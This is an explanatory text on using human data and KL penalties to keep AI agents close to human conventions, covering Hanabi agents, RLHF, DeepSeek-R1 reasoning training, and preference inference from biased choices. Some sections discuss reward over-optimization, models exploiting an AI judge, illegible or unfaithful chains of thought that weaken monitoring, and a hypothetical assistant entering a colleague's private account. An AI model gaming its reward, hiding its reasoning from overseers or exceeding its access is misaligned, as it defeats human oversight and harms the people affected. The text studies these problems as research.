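With enough human games, an agent can learn the conventions directly. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a behavioral clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, then trained a best response to the clone, as Carroll and colleagues had done in Overcooked. The best response scored 23.19 with the clone, while the clone scored 19.72 with a copy of itself. The researchers took this large gain as a sign that the best response might be exploiting flaws in the clone that real people don't have.

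Their own method, piKL3, applies the KL penalty from Diplomacy in three steps:

1. Build a better model of people. Two players search ahead before each move, with a penalty for departing from the clone. The regularization strength λ varies from about 1 to 10, which produces players of different skill. A new model then learns to imitate 250,000 of their games.
2. Train a best response to this model, with a weak penalty (λ = 0.1) for moves the original clone considers unlikely. Even a move that people choose a fiftieth as often as another needs to earn only about 0.4 points more.
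3. During real games, search ahead again, with a strong penalty (λ = 2) for departing from the policy learned in step 2. The search then overrules that policy mainly when it foresees a serious mistake, which is most likely in situations that training didn't cover.

In the first trial, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with a human expert, one with the baseline agent (the best response to the plain clone) and one with piKL3. They weren't told which partner was which. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

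| Participants | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The averages for all participants have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the trial doesn't show which of the two agents is better, and their lead over the human experts could be chance. The effect of an expert's partner is much clearer, since experts scored 23.14 with one another but only 9.12 with beginners. Beginners' mistakes explain part of this, but the same beginners scored more than 5 points higher with either agent than with experts. Expert conventions seem to help little with someone who doesn't know them, whereas the agents had learned from players of every level.

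In the second trial, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents and knowing which was which. They averaged 21.21 points with the baseline and 22.23 with piKL3 (p = 0.097), and got a perfect score in 22.5% of games with the baseline and 31.9% with piKL3 (p = 0.058). Both results favor piKL3, but neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Hu and colleagues didn't test the three steps separately, so it isn't clear which helped. They name the amount of human data as the method's main limitation.

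### A challenge with few human games

Dizdarević and colleagues set up their challenge to encourage methods that need less data. They released only 1,858 of their two-player games, 1,000 for training and 858 for checking progress. A competing agent then plays 1,000 games with two human proxies.

The researchers built these proxies with a KL penalty too. They trained clones on nearly all of the human games they had, then improved the clones through self-play while penalizing departures from the original clones' play. When paired with copies of themselves, the clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, compared with 0.1% or fewer for the proxies. The proxies still predicted 63% of moves in unseen human games, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. In a separate experiment, an agent trained without the penalty drifted away from human play, as in Diplomacy, and predicted only 33%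 of human moves.

The first results, from 2025, were as follows.

| Agent | Human games available | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
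| Behavioral clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Best response to a clone, full dataset | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 |

OBL's assumptions about partners helped more than a thousand human games and less than a hundred thousand. Performance also depended heavily on how an agent used the thousand games. The small clone predicted human moves better than the other agents with limited data, getting 46% right, but it had the lowest score. The best response to a clone predicted only 25% of moves and scored 19.41.

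The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, without training it on Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. With three players it averaged 14.62, more than any other agent limited to the released games, though that comparison didn't include OBL. The model played only 100 games in each setting, and language models have since improved so much that these scores are a poor guide to current models.

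The proxies are also an imperfect substitute for people. They learned from a community that follows the H-Group conventions, and the KL-penalized self-play made them steadier than the clones. OBL scored about 4 points more with the proxies than with the earlier clone of Board Game Arena players. The best response trained on the full dataset had a further advantage, because it learned from largely the same games as its test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues left a comparison between the proxies and real players to future work.

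### Why driving needed less human data

Self-play with a KL penalty worked well in driving with 30 minutes of human data but poorly in Hanabi with 1,000 games. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the Hanabi data contained more human decisions. At ten steps per second, 30 minutes of driving contains 18,000 decisions, while 1,000 games of about 65 turns contain about 65,000.

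A more likely reason is that the driver had less to learn from people. Self-play alone had already taught it to avoid most accidents, and its main fault was driving too fast. Almost every second of a recording shows how fast people drive. Hanabi's conventions, by contrast, each apply only in certain situations, and some are uncommon. In one game between proxies that the researchers annotated, the players gave 14 correct hints meaning "play this card" but only one to save a 2 from being discarded.

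The reward also corrects different mistakes in the two tasks. If a driving anchor turns too early, the agent hits something and loses points, whatever the other cars expected. In Hanabi, when the anchor is wrong or unsure about a hint, two copies of the agent can settle on their own meaning and score well together, so their reward doesn't correct them if people would read the hint differently. A best response trains with the clone instead, so a private code doesn't raise its score unless the clone happens to respond to it. This may be why the best response made better use of the same thousand games.

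The driving tests were also less demanding, because most of them used cars that replayed recorded driving. The agent had to predict those cars but didn't have to make its own intentions clear to them. A driver who edges forward at a junction is sending a signal that other people have to read correctly. Learning to send such signals might take more than half an hour of human data.

A small dataset could still be enough in Hanabi if an agent used it only to choose among conventions, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents did to choose which side of the road to drive on. OBL already produces competent play that doesn't depend on private conventions, so an agent would need human games only to learn the conventions that don't follow from OBL's assumptions.

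## Language models: keeping training close to human text

Hanabi players can write down their conventions in one collection, but English speakers rely on far more, including the meaning of nearly every word. Developers of language models therefore start with human text. When they later train a model on human ratings, they usually add a KL penalty that keeps it close to where it started. Since 2025, some developers have weakened or dropped this penalty when training models on mathematics and programming. Their models became much better at solving problems, but some wrote reasoning that people find hard to follow.

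### A clone of human writing

A language model reads and writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This is behavioral cloning in which the preceding text is the situation and the next token is the action.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that get a high score from the reward model. The language model maximizes

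average of r(x) − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for a text x and π is the model in training. The reference model π₀ is usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. This is the objective from Diplomacy, with the reference model as the anchor.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty stops the model from exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers often calculate the penalty for each token, as λ × (log π − log π₀), whereas the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. If the reference model begins an answer with "Certainly" 2% of the time and the model in training does so 40% of the time, the penalty for each opening "Certainly" is λ × log 20, or about 3λ.

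### The reference model as a prior

Without a penalty, the best policy is to write only the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is a problem even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a model that writes birthday poems, for example, would send everyone the same poem. They also list earlier experiments in translation, summarization, story generation and programming in which training for reward alone made text less fluent or less varied.

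With the penalty, as in Diplomacy, the best policy's probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/λ), then scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the result of updating the prior on that evidence. The smaller λ is, the stronger the evidence.

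Suppose the reference model answers a complaint with a friendly reply 60% of the time, a formal one 39% of the time and an insult 1% of the time. The friendly and formal replies each get a reward of 1, and the insult gets −1. At λ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each polite reply by e², or about 7.4, and the probability of the insult by e⁻², or about 0.14. After the results are scaled to sum to 100%, the model gives the friendly reply 60.6% of the time, the formal one 39.4% and the insult 0.02%. The two polite replies keep their relative proportions. Without the penalty, a model that always gave the formal reply would get the same reward as one that used both polite replies, so training could eliminate the friendly one by chance.

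*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. Many policies give only right answers, and the penalty selects one of them. As λ approaches zero, the policy given by the formula approaches one that drops the reference model's wrong answers and keeps its right answers in their original proportions.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives developers little help in choosing λ.

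### An anchor that describes writers, not a partner

In Diplomacy and Hanabi, the anchor was a model of the kind of person the agent would play with. A language model's anchor imitates writers in general, and the penalty applies only to what the model writes, so the penalty contains no information about a particular user. If a customer wants one-line answers, for example, the penalty does not make the model's answers shorter, and it may even keep them long.

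Keeping training close to human text preserves the conventions of the language that the model and its users share. In RLHF, the reward also helps preserve them, because people are unlikely to prefer an answer they can't read.

That protection is missing when a computer checks only the final answer to a problem. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, then reads it to produce the answer. Because the same model writes and reads the reasoning, it can use a private code, as two copies of an agent can in self-play. Unless the developers add some other reward or penalty, the model's score does not drop if nobody else can follow its reasoning.

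### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero under nearly these conditions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers took a pretrained model and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model learns from worked solutions. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether each one was correct and whether it kept the reasoning separate from the final answer. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to

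(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common of several answers. Both of these later scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also learned to write longer responses and check its work, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

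R1-Zero was pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so it did not learn from scratch as AlphaGo Zero did. Its success shows that a model that has first learned from human text can do without human demonstrations of reasoning at a later stage of training.

Its developers also kept a KL penalty, but a very weak one, with λ = 0.001. If the trained model makes a text a million times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is 0.001 × log 1,000,000, or about 0.014, while a correct answer adds a full point to the reward. Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. This happened about 25 times over 10,400 steps, and each replacement removed the penalty for all the drift up to that point.

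R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two languages it had mainly learned from in pretraining. This fits the comparison with self-play, since the model could use its own mixed-language notes and the reward didn't depend on anyone else reading them.

### Restoring readable reasoning

The developers first trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style to make its output easier to read. They then resumed reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of its words that were in the intended language. Later stages added examples of writing and other general tasks, and a reward for answers that people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores at each stage.

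| Test | R1-Zero | After human-style examples | After more training on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high school olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

Training on the human-style examples lowered the model's score by 19 points on the AIME and 30 on the Chinese contest, but made it far better at following instructions. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Further training recovered all of it on the AIME but only about two-thirds on the Chinese contest. The final model also scored 71.5 on graduate-level science questions, below R1-Zero's 75.8. The developers changed several things between stages, so we can't conclude from the table that the examples caused the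 lasting losses.

A separate experiment tested the language reward on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages in its reasoning more and more as training continued. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics, but slightly worse in programming.

### Dropping the penalty

Two months after R1, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released a training method with no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty makes sense in RLHF, which aims to adjust a model without changing it much, but not for a reasoning model, which has to change a great deal. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 50% on the AIME. DeepSeek had trained the same base model in the R1-Zero style and reached 47% with twice as many steps. *UloRL* (2025), a later method for very long answers, also omits the penalty.

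*DAPO* doesn't show how much dropping the penalty helped. Its table of improvements starts with a standard method at 30% and reaches 50% by adding five other changes one at a time, but it includes no separate test of the penalty. DAPO also still limits how far the model can move in each round, because training stops making a token more likely once its probability is 1.28 times what it was at the start of the round. This slows the model's movement without limiting the total, since a token that begins at 0.1% could reach about 14% after twenty rounds.

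Other evidence suggests that the best penalty strength depends on the task. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics, while other subjects benefit from different strengths. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the algorithm used for R1-Zero needed a penalty when rewards were rare, and without one its errors increased during training. But those models started from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to recent copies of themselves, so it only steadied training and contained no human prior.

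A penalty can also slow the damage from a badly chosen reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested models rewarded for being certain of their answers, whether or not the answers were right. Such models tend to grow more certain during training until their performance collapses. A weak KL penalty slowed this process in models of two sizes.

Some of the evidence against the penalty may come from a common mistake in calculating it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one widely used version, which matches the formula published for R1, pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction on average. Corrected versions did better on mathematics and other tasks. Comparing the faulty version with no penalty therefore doesn't show whether a correct penalty would help.

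### Whether people can still read the reasoning

One way to notice that a model is planning something harmful is to read its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two requirements. Reasoning is legible if a typical person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it includes every step the model needed. A complete argument in a language the reader doesn't know has full coverage but isn't legible.

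Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that training on examples limits how far a model's language can drift, but training on checkable answers does not. In their experiments, drift appeared when a model had to learn a new kind of reasoning, but not when the pretrained model could already do the task. They also prove that developers can't limit drift without limiting the reward the model can expect. The DeepSeek experiment suggests that the loss of reward can be small, but its model had already learned from examples of reasoning, so the loss may be larger for a model learning something entirely new.

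*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models. The Chinese models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably easier to read. One would expect the contrast between reasoning and answer if only the answer had to make sense to somebody else, though measurements of legibility depend on more than training.

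However, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a note on the forum LessWrong, reports a repeat of the R1 test that used the same code but had a different company run the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no sample scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Much of the garbled text may therefore have come from how the first company ran R1, not from R1's training.

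### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

The reasoning a model writes out may not be the reasoning that led to its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. According to *TRACE* (2026), which summarizes such work, models trained by reinforcement learning usually do not mention the hints they used. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes correcting this by also rewarding reasoning that a reader can verify and that affects the answer.

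Training on answers alone can produce mostly sound reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) checked 1,768 correct answers to logic problems from a model rewarded only for its final answers. Of about 89,000 steps, 94.6% followed logically from the problem, compared with 98.2% for a model trained on correct proofs. This is strong evidence that the steps were valid, but a model can write a valid proof after reaching its answer some other way.

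Researchers can test for that by removing or changing steps and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models and found that most of their reasoning didn't affect their answers. The steps mattered much more for two models trained by reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites research in which training for reasoning made models less likely to follow a corrupted step. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model that ignores a corrupted step may have noticed the error rather than failed to use its reasoning.

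### Pretraining without human text

Most of the recent projects that claim to train language models with "zero data" start from a model that has already learned from human text. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2026), for example, uses one copy of a pretrained model to invent problems and another to solve them, which raised a small model's mathematics score by 6.49 points.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed human text from pretraining itself. They started two networks from random values, a generator and a learner, and repeated three steps:

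1. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language.
2. A computer runs the programs, which produce sequences of bytes.
3. The learner trains to predict each next byte. The generator earns reward for programs that continue to change the learner in the direction in which it has recently been changing.

The generator's final reward favors patterns that extend what the learner has already learned. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but random bytes are always hard to predict and teach the learner nothing.

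The learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech, music and DNA with more computing power, though it never trained on any of them. It improved much more slowly when the programs were random. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also reverse a string or add numbers after seeing several examples, with no further training.

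These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. On text and code, they did worse than models trained on artificial sequences from hand-designed grammars, a human prior suited to language. The researchers also used prediction errors on real text and DNA to choose some training settings, so a little information from natural data reached the models. The generator had a KL penalty too, but it kept the generator close to a source of random programs.

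Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from "contingent information" about a particular world. They conclude that self-play can supply the patterns but not the contingent information, and they don't propose it as a replacement for natural data. The meanings of English words are contingent in this sense, because another community could have used the same sounds for different things. Self-play had the same limit in the game with conventions A and B.

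### When the reward is wrong

So far, the penalty has protected a model's language and the variety of its output. Developers also hope it will stop the model from exploiting errors in its reward, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Reward models learned from ratings always contain errors, partly because raters disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which pairs of raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. As training continues, a model's answers improve at first, but later the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. When DeepSeek's developers trained with a reward for helpfulness, the reward went up as the model's performance in programming contests went down. For the final R1, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

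A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from a reference model but doesn't distinguish real improvements from other changes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) summarizes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the reward a model received at the same distance from the reference model but did not improve its real quality. Stopping training early would have worked about as well.

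*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers trained a model to score well with an AI judge, using either no penalty or one of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, then had a stronger judge grade the answers. The model exploited the first judge's weaknesses in much the same way at every strength.

### Rare errors with enormous rewards

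A penalty can fail even when it keeps a model extremely close to its anchor. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are rare but more common than in a normal distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose a reward model occasionally gives a worthless text a score of x by mistake. The reference model writes such a text with probability q. A trained model writes it with probability α = 10/x and otherwise behaves like the reference model, so its average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is approximately

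α × log(α/q).

The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where q = 1/x², with a light-tailed one, where q = e⁻ˣ.

| Mistaken score x | How often the model writes the text | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.69 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.012 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

With light-tailed errors, the divergence stays near 10 however large the mistaken score is. With heavy-tailed errors, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain in reward stays the same. In the last row, the model answers like the reference model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and writes worthless text once, which raises its reward by 10 without making its users any better off.

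Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises real quality without limit. The scores of the two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for a text with an unusually high score, the highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

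The disaster in the table is therefore possible but doesn't seem to threaten the reward models they tested. Training might also never find such a policy, since other policies score well too. Developers can rule out the disaster by capping the reward, as a simple check for a correct answer does. But the encouraging result assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails for real reward models. For example, if a model scores longer answers higher, its errors depend on how much useful detail the answers contain.

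### Imperfect anchors and unfamiliar states

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues raised a different objection, that the anchor imitates people imperfectly. Suppose people in some new situation would take a harmful action once in a billion times. An imitator with no training data from that situation can't estimate such a low probability reliably, and might put it at one in a thousand. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for always taking the action is then 0.1 × log 1,000, or 0.69. With a perfect imitator, it would be 0.1 × log 1,000,000,000, or 2.07. If the action earns one extra point of reward, only the perfect imitator's penalty is large enough to prevent it.

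This matters most for capable agents because they are more likely to reach situations the human data doesn't cover. A larger λ would help in this example, but it would also hold the agent back in familiar situations where it could safely improve on people.

Another proposal is to compare the states that the two policies reach instead of the actions they take. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that penalties on actions can be ineffective and suggested penalizing unusual states. For example, an office assistant might start a 1,000-step job by logging in to a colleague's private account, which the reference model would do 1% of the time, and then work normally. That action has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, which averages only 0.0046 per step. But the assistant spends nearly the whole job in a state that the reference model rarely visits, so comparing states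 gives a divergence of about 4.6.

Comparing states would catch this assistant, but it doesn't solve heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to penalties on states, because an agent can still very rarely visit a state with an enormous mistaken reward.

Despite these objections, the penalty still helps a model keep the fluency and variety it learned from human text, as Korbak and colleagues explain, even if it doesn't ensure that the model behaves well.

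### Imitating how people misjudge probability

Training can also use an assumption about human perception instead of human text or ratings. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses such an assumption to explain why models learn better from their own fresh answers (online training) than from a fixed collection of answers (offline training). Online training is slower and more expensive.

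Their explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. A common formula for the perceived probability of doing at least as well as some outcome, when the true probability is a, is

a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1 for most people. At γ = 0.6, a 1% chance feels like about 6%, and a 90% chance feels like about 70%.

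Liu and colleagues argue that a language model should be trained on answers in the proportions in which people would perceive it to produce them. The model's own answers come closer to those proportions than a fixed collection of answers does. Liu and colleagues also prove that a standard training technique, which ignores some changes once a token's probability has moved too far, is a special case of sampling according to people's distorted perception of probability.

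They then built the distortion into training with two changes, which they call "humanline":

1. Every few steps, replace the reference model with the version of the trained model from one step earlier.
2. Before calculating the training signal, limit the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability for each token. In most experiments the limits were 0.22 and 4.48.

In tests of following instructions, models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons against a stronger model as models trained offline. With the humanline changes, offline training matched online training and, for one algorithm, ran more than six times as fast. In mathematics, a model trained with the humanline method matched the 59.3% accuracy of standard online training while generating new answers only one sixty-fourth as often. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's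 a Little Bit Human*, the developers of the Chinese coding model GLM-5 have combined humanline and online training.

The method still needs reasonably good data. Training on the quarter of the answers that were least likely under the reference model gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

The results are stronger evidence that the method works than that it works because of human perception. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which would help even if its only effect were to keep training up to date with the model's current behavior. Limiting the ratios closed the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments about money and assumed it also applies to text. They didn't measure how likely people think a model's answers are, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

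## Assistants: inferring what a person wants from imperfect choices

In Overcooked or Hanabi, the game's score defines success for an AI teammate. An assistant that acts for someone has to infer what that person wants, often from their past choices. Those choices are an imperfect guide because people give in to temptation, misjudge how long things take and act on false beliefs.

A good assistant has to expect people's errors without copying them. If someone often leaves home late, for example, it can remind them to leave earlier.

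### Working backward from choices to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain a person's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns it. An assistant can use the inferred reward to help in situations where it has never observed the person acting, and it may find a better way to reach the goal than the person did.

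To infer a reward, a program needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common one is noisy rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × r(a)).

Here r(a) is how much the person values action a, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option they value most.

Suppose an office worker is offered a snack every afternoon and takes it 80% of the time. At β = 1, the formula implies that taking the snack is worth log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more to them than abstaining. An assistant that does the shopping should therefore keep buying it.

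Now suppose seeing the snack adds 2 to its pull without making the person any happier to have eaten it. The true difference in value is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and the assistant should stop buying the snack. Under both explanations, the person takes the snack 80% of the time, so watching the same choice for another year would not help the assistant decide between them.

It might help to observe what the person orders a week ahead. If the snack tempts them only when it is in sight, they should choose it 35% of the time. If temptation doesn't affect their choice, they should still choose it 80% of the time. But even if the assistant observes 35%, its designers have to assume that the advance choice reflects what the person really wants. Someone could object that people are too strict with themselves when they plan ahead.

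### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from mistakes

The problem extends beyond temptation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behavior with a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Any reward can fit, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

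More data doesn't solve this, since the proof already assumes that the assistant knows the person's whole policy. Caution doesn't solve it either, because whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't by themselves establish what ought to be.

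Scientists often deal with competing explanations by choosing the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of anyone's behavior are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
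- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

Each of these takes barely more space to describe than the behavior itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper argues only informally that realistic explanations are longer, but it proves that reversing both the goals and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length with exactly the opposite goals. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to determine even whether someone likes or hates what they choose.

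Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behavior. Some of these are hard to dispute, such as the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of everything they do. But it doesn't settle the case of the snack, because someone can usually get what they want and still be bad at resisting snacks. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, so designers can't simply adopt a single human view.

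### Building in known mistakes

One response is to give the assistant a model of mistakes that psychologists have already documented. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for temptation and false beliefs. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d steps away feels worth only

value / (1 + k × d),

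where k is the person's impatience.

Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 15. A walker is three steps from the donut shop and four from the cafe. The donut feels worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal 15/5 = 3, so the walker heads for the cafe. The route passes the donut shop. At its door, the donut feels worth 10 and the meal, one step away, feels worth 15/2 = 7.5, so the walker goes in.

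The researchers' program models walkers like this one, those who foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it, and those who don't know which shops are open. It uses the observed routes to calculate the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases.

In one test, a walker went to the donut shop on two of three trips and took a detour to the cafe on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as a random error.

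Evans and colleagues also showed these trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Even if the program's inferences closely matched people's, both could be wrong about the walker's preferences.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Designers may not think of every mistake people make, and assuming the wrong one can mislead an assistant. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that explains the behavior by impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

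Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce how a person turns goals into actions, including the mistakes. They then searched for the goals that would make the network behave as the person did. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they still needed an assumption, and they tried two. In one version, they gave the program the person's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it none of the goals, but first trained the network to plan perfectly and then adjusted it to the person.

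They tested the program on 12 kinds of simulated people, who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some were impatient, overconfident or overly cautious, and half of them also acted with random noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant would earn for these people by pursuing the goals it inferred.

| Assumption about the person | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
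| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, starting from random values | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming either kind of rationality, but it failed almost completely when it neither started from a model of perfect planning nor had any known goals.

The network also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. When the simulated person was rational, the exact method earned 98.1% of the maximum and the learned versions earned less than 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are less discouraging. The exact method averaged only 71.9% over all 12 kinds of simulated people and did very badly with some of the noisy ones, so accurate planning helped only when the assumption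 about the person was roughly right.

### How mistakes can reveal goals

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that some mistakes reveal more about what a person wants than perfect rationality would. For example, a perfectly rational person takes a snack every time, whether they value it at 0.1 more than abstaining or at 10 more. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so their choices show how much they want it.

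The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so watching them revealed almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Watching them gave about as much information as being told which two of the four sets to rule out.

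Inferring what a person wants from their choices works only if the program has an accurate model of how that person makes decisions. When the program wrongly assumed that biased people were rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one farther away. The program would conclude that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

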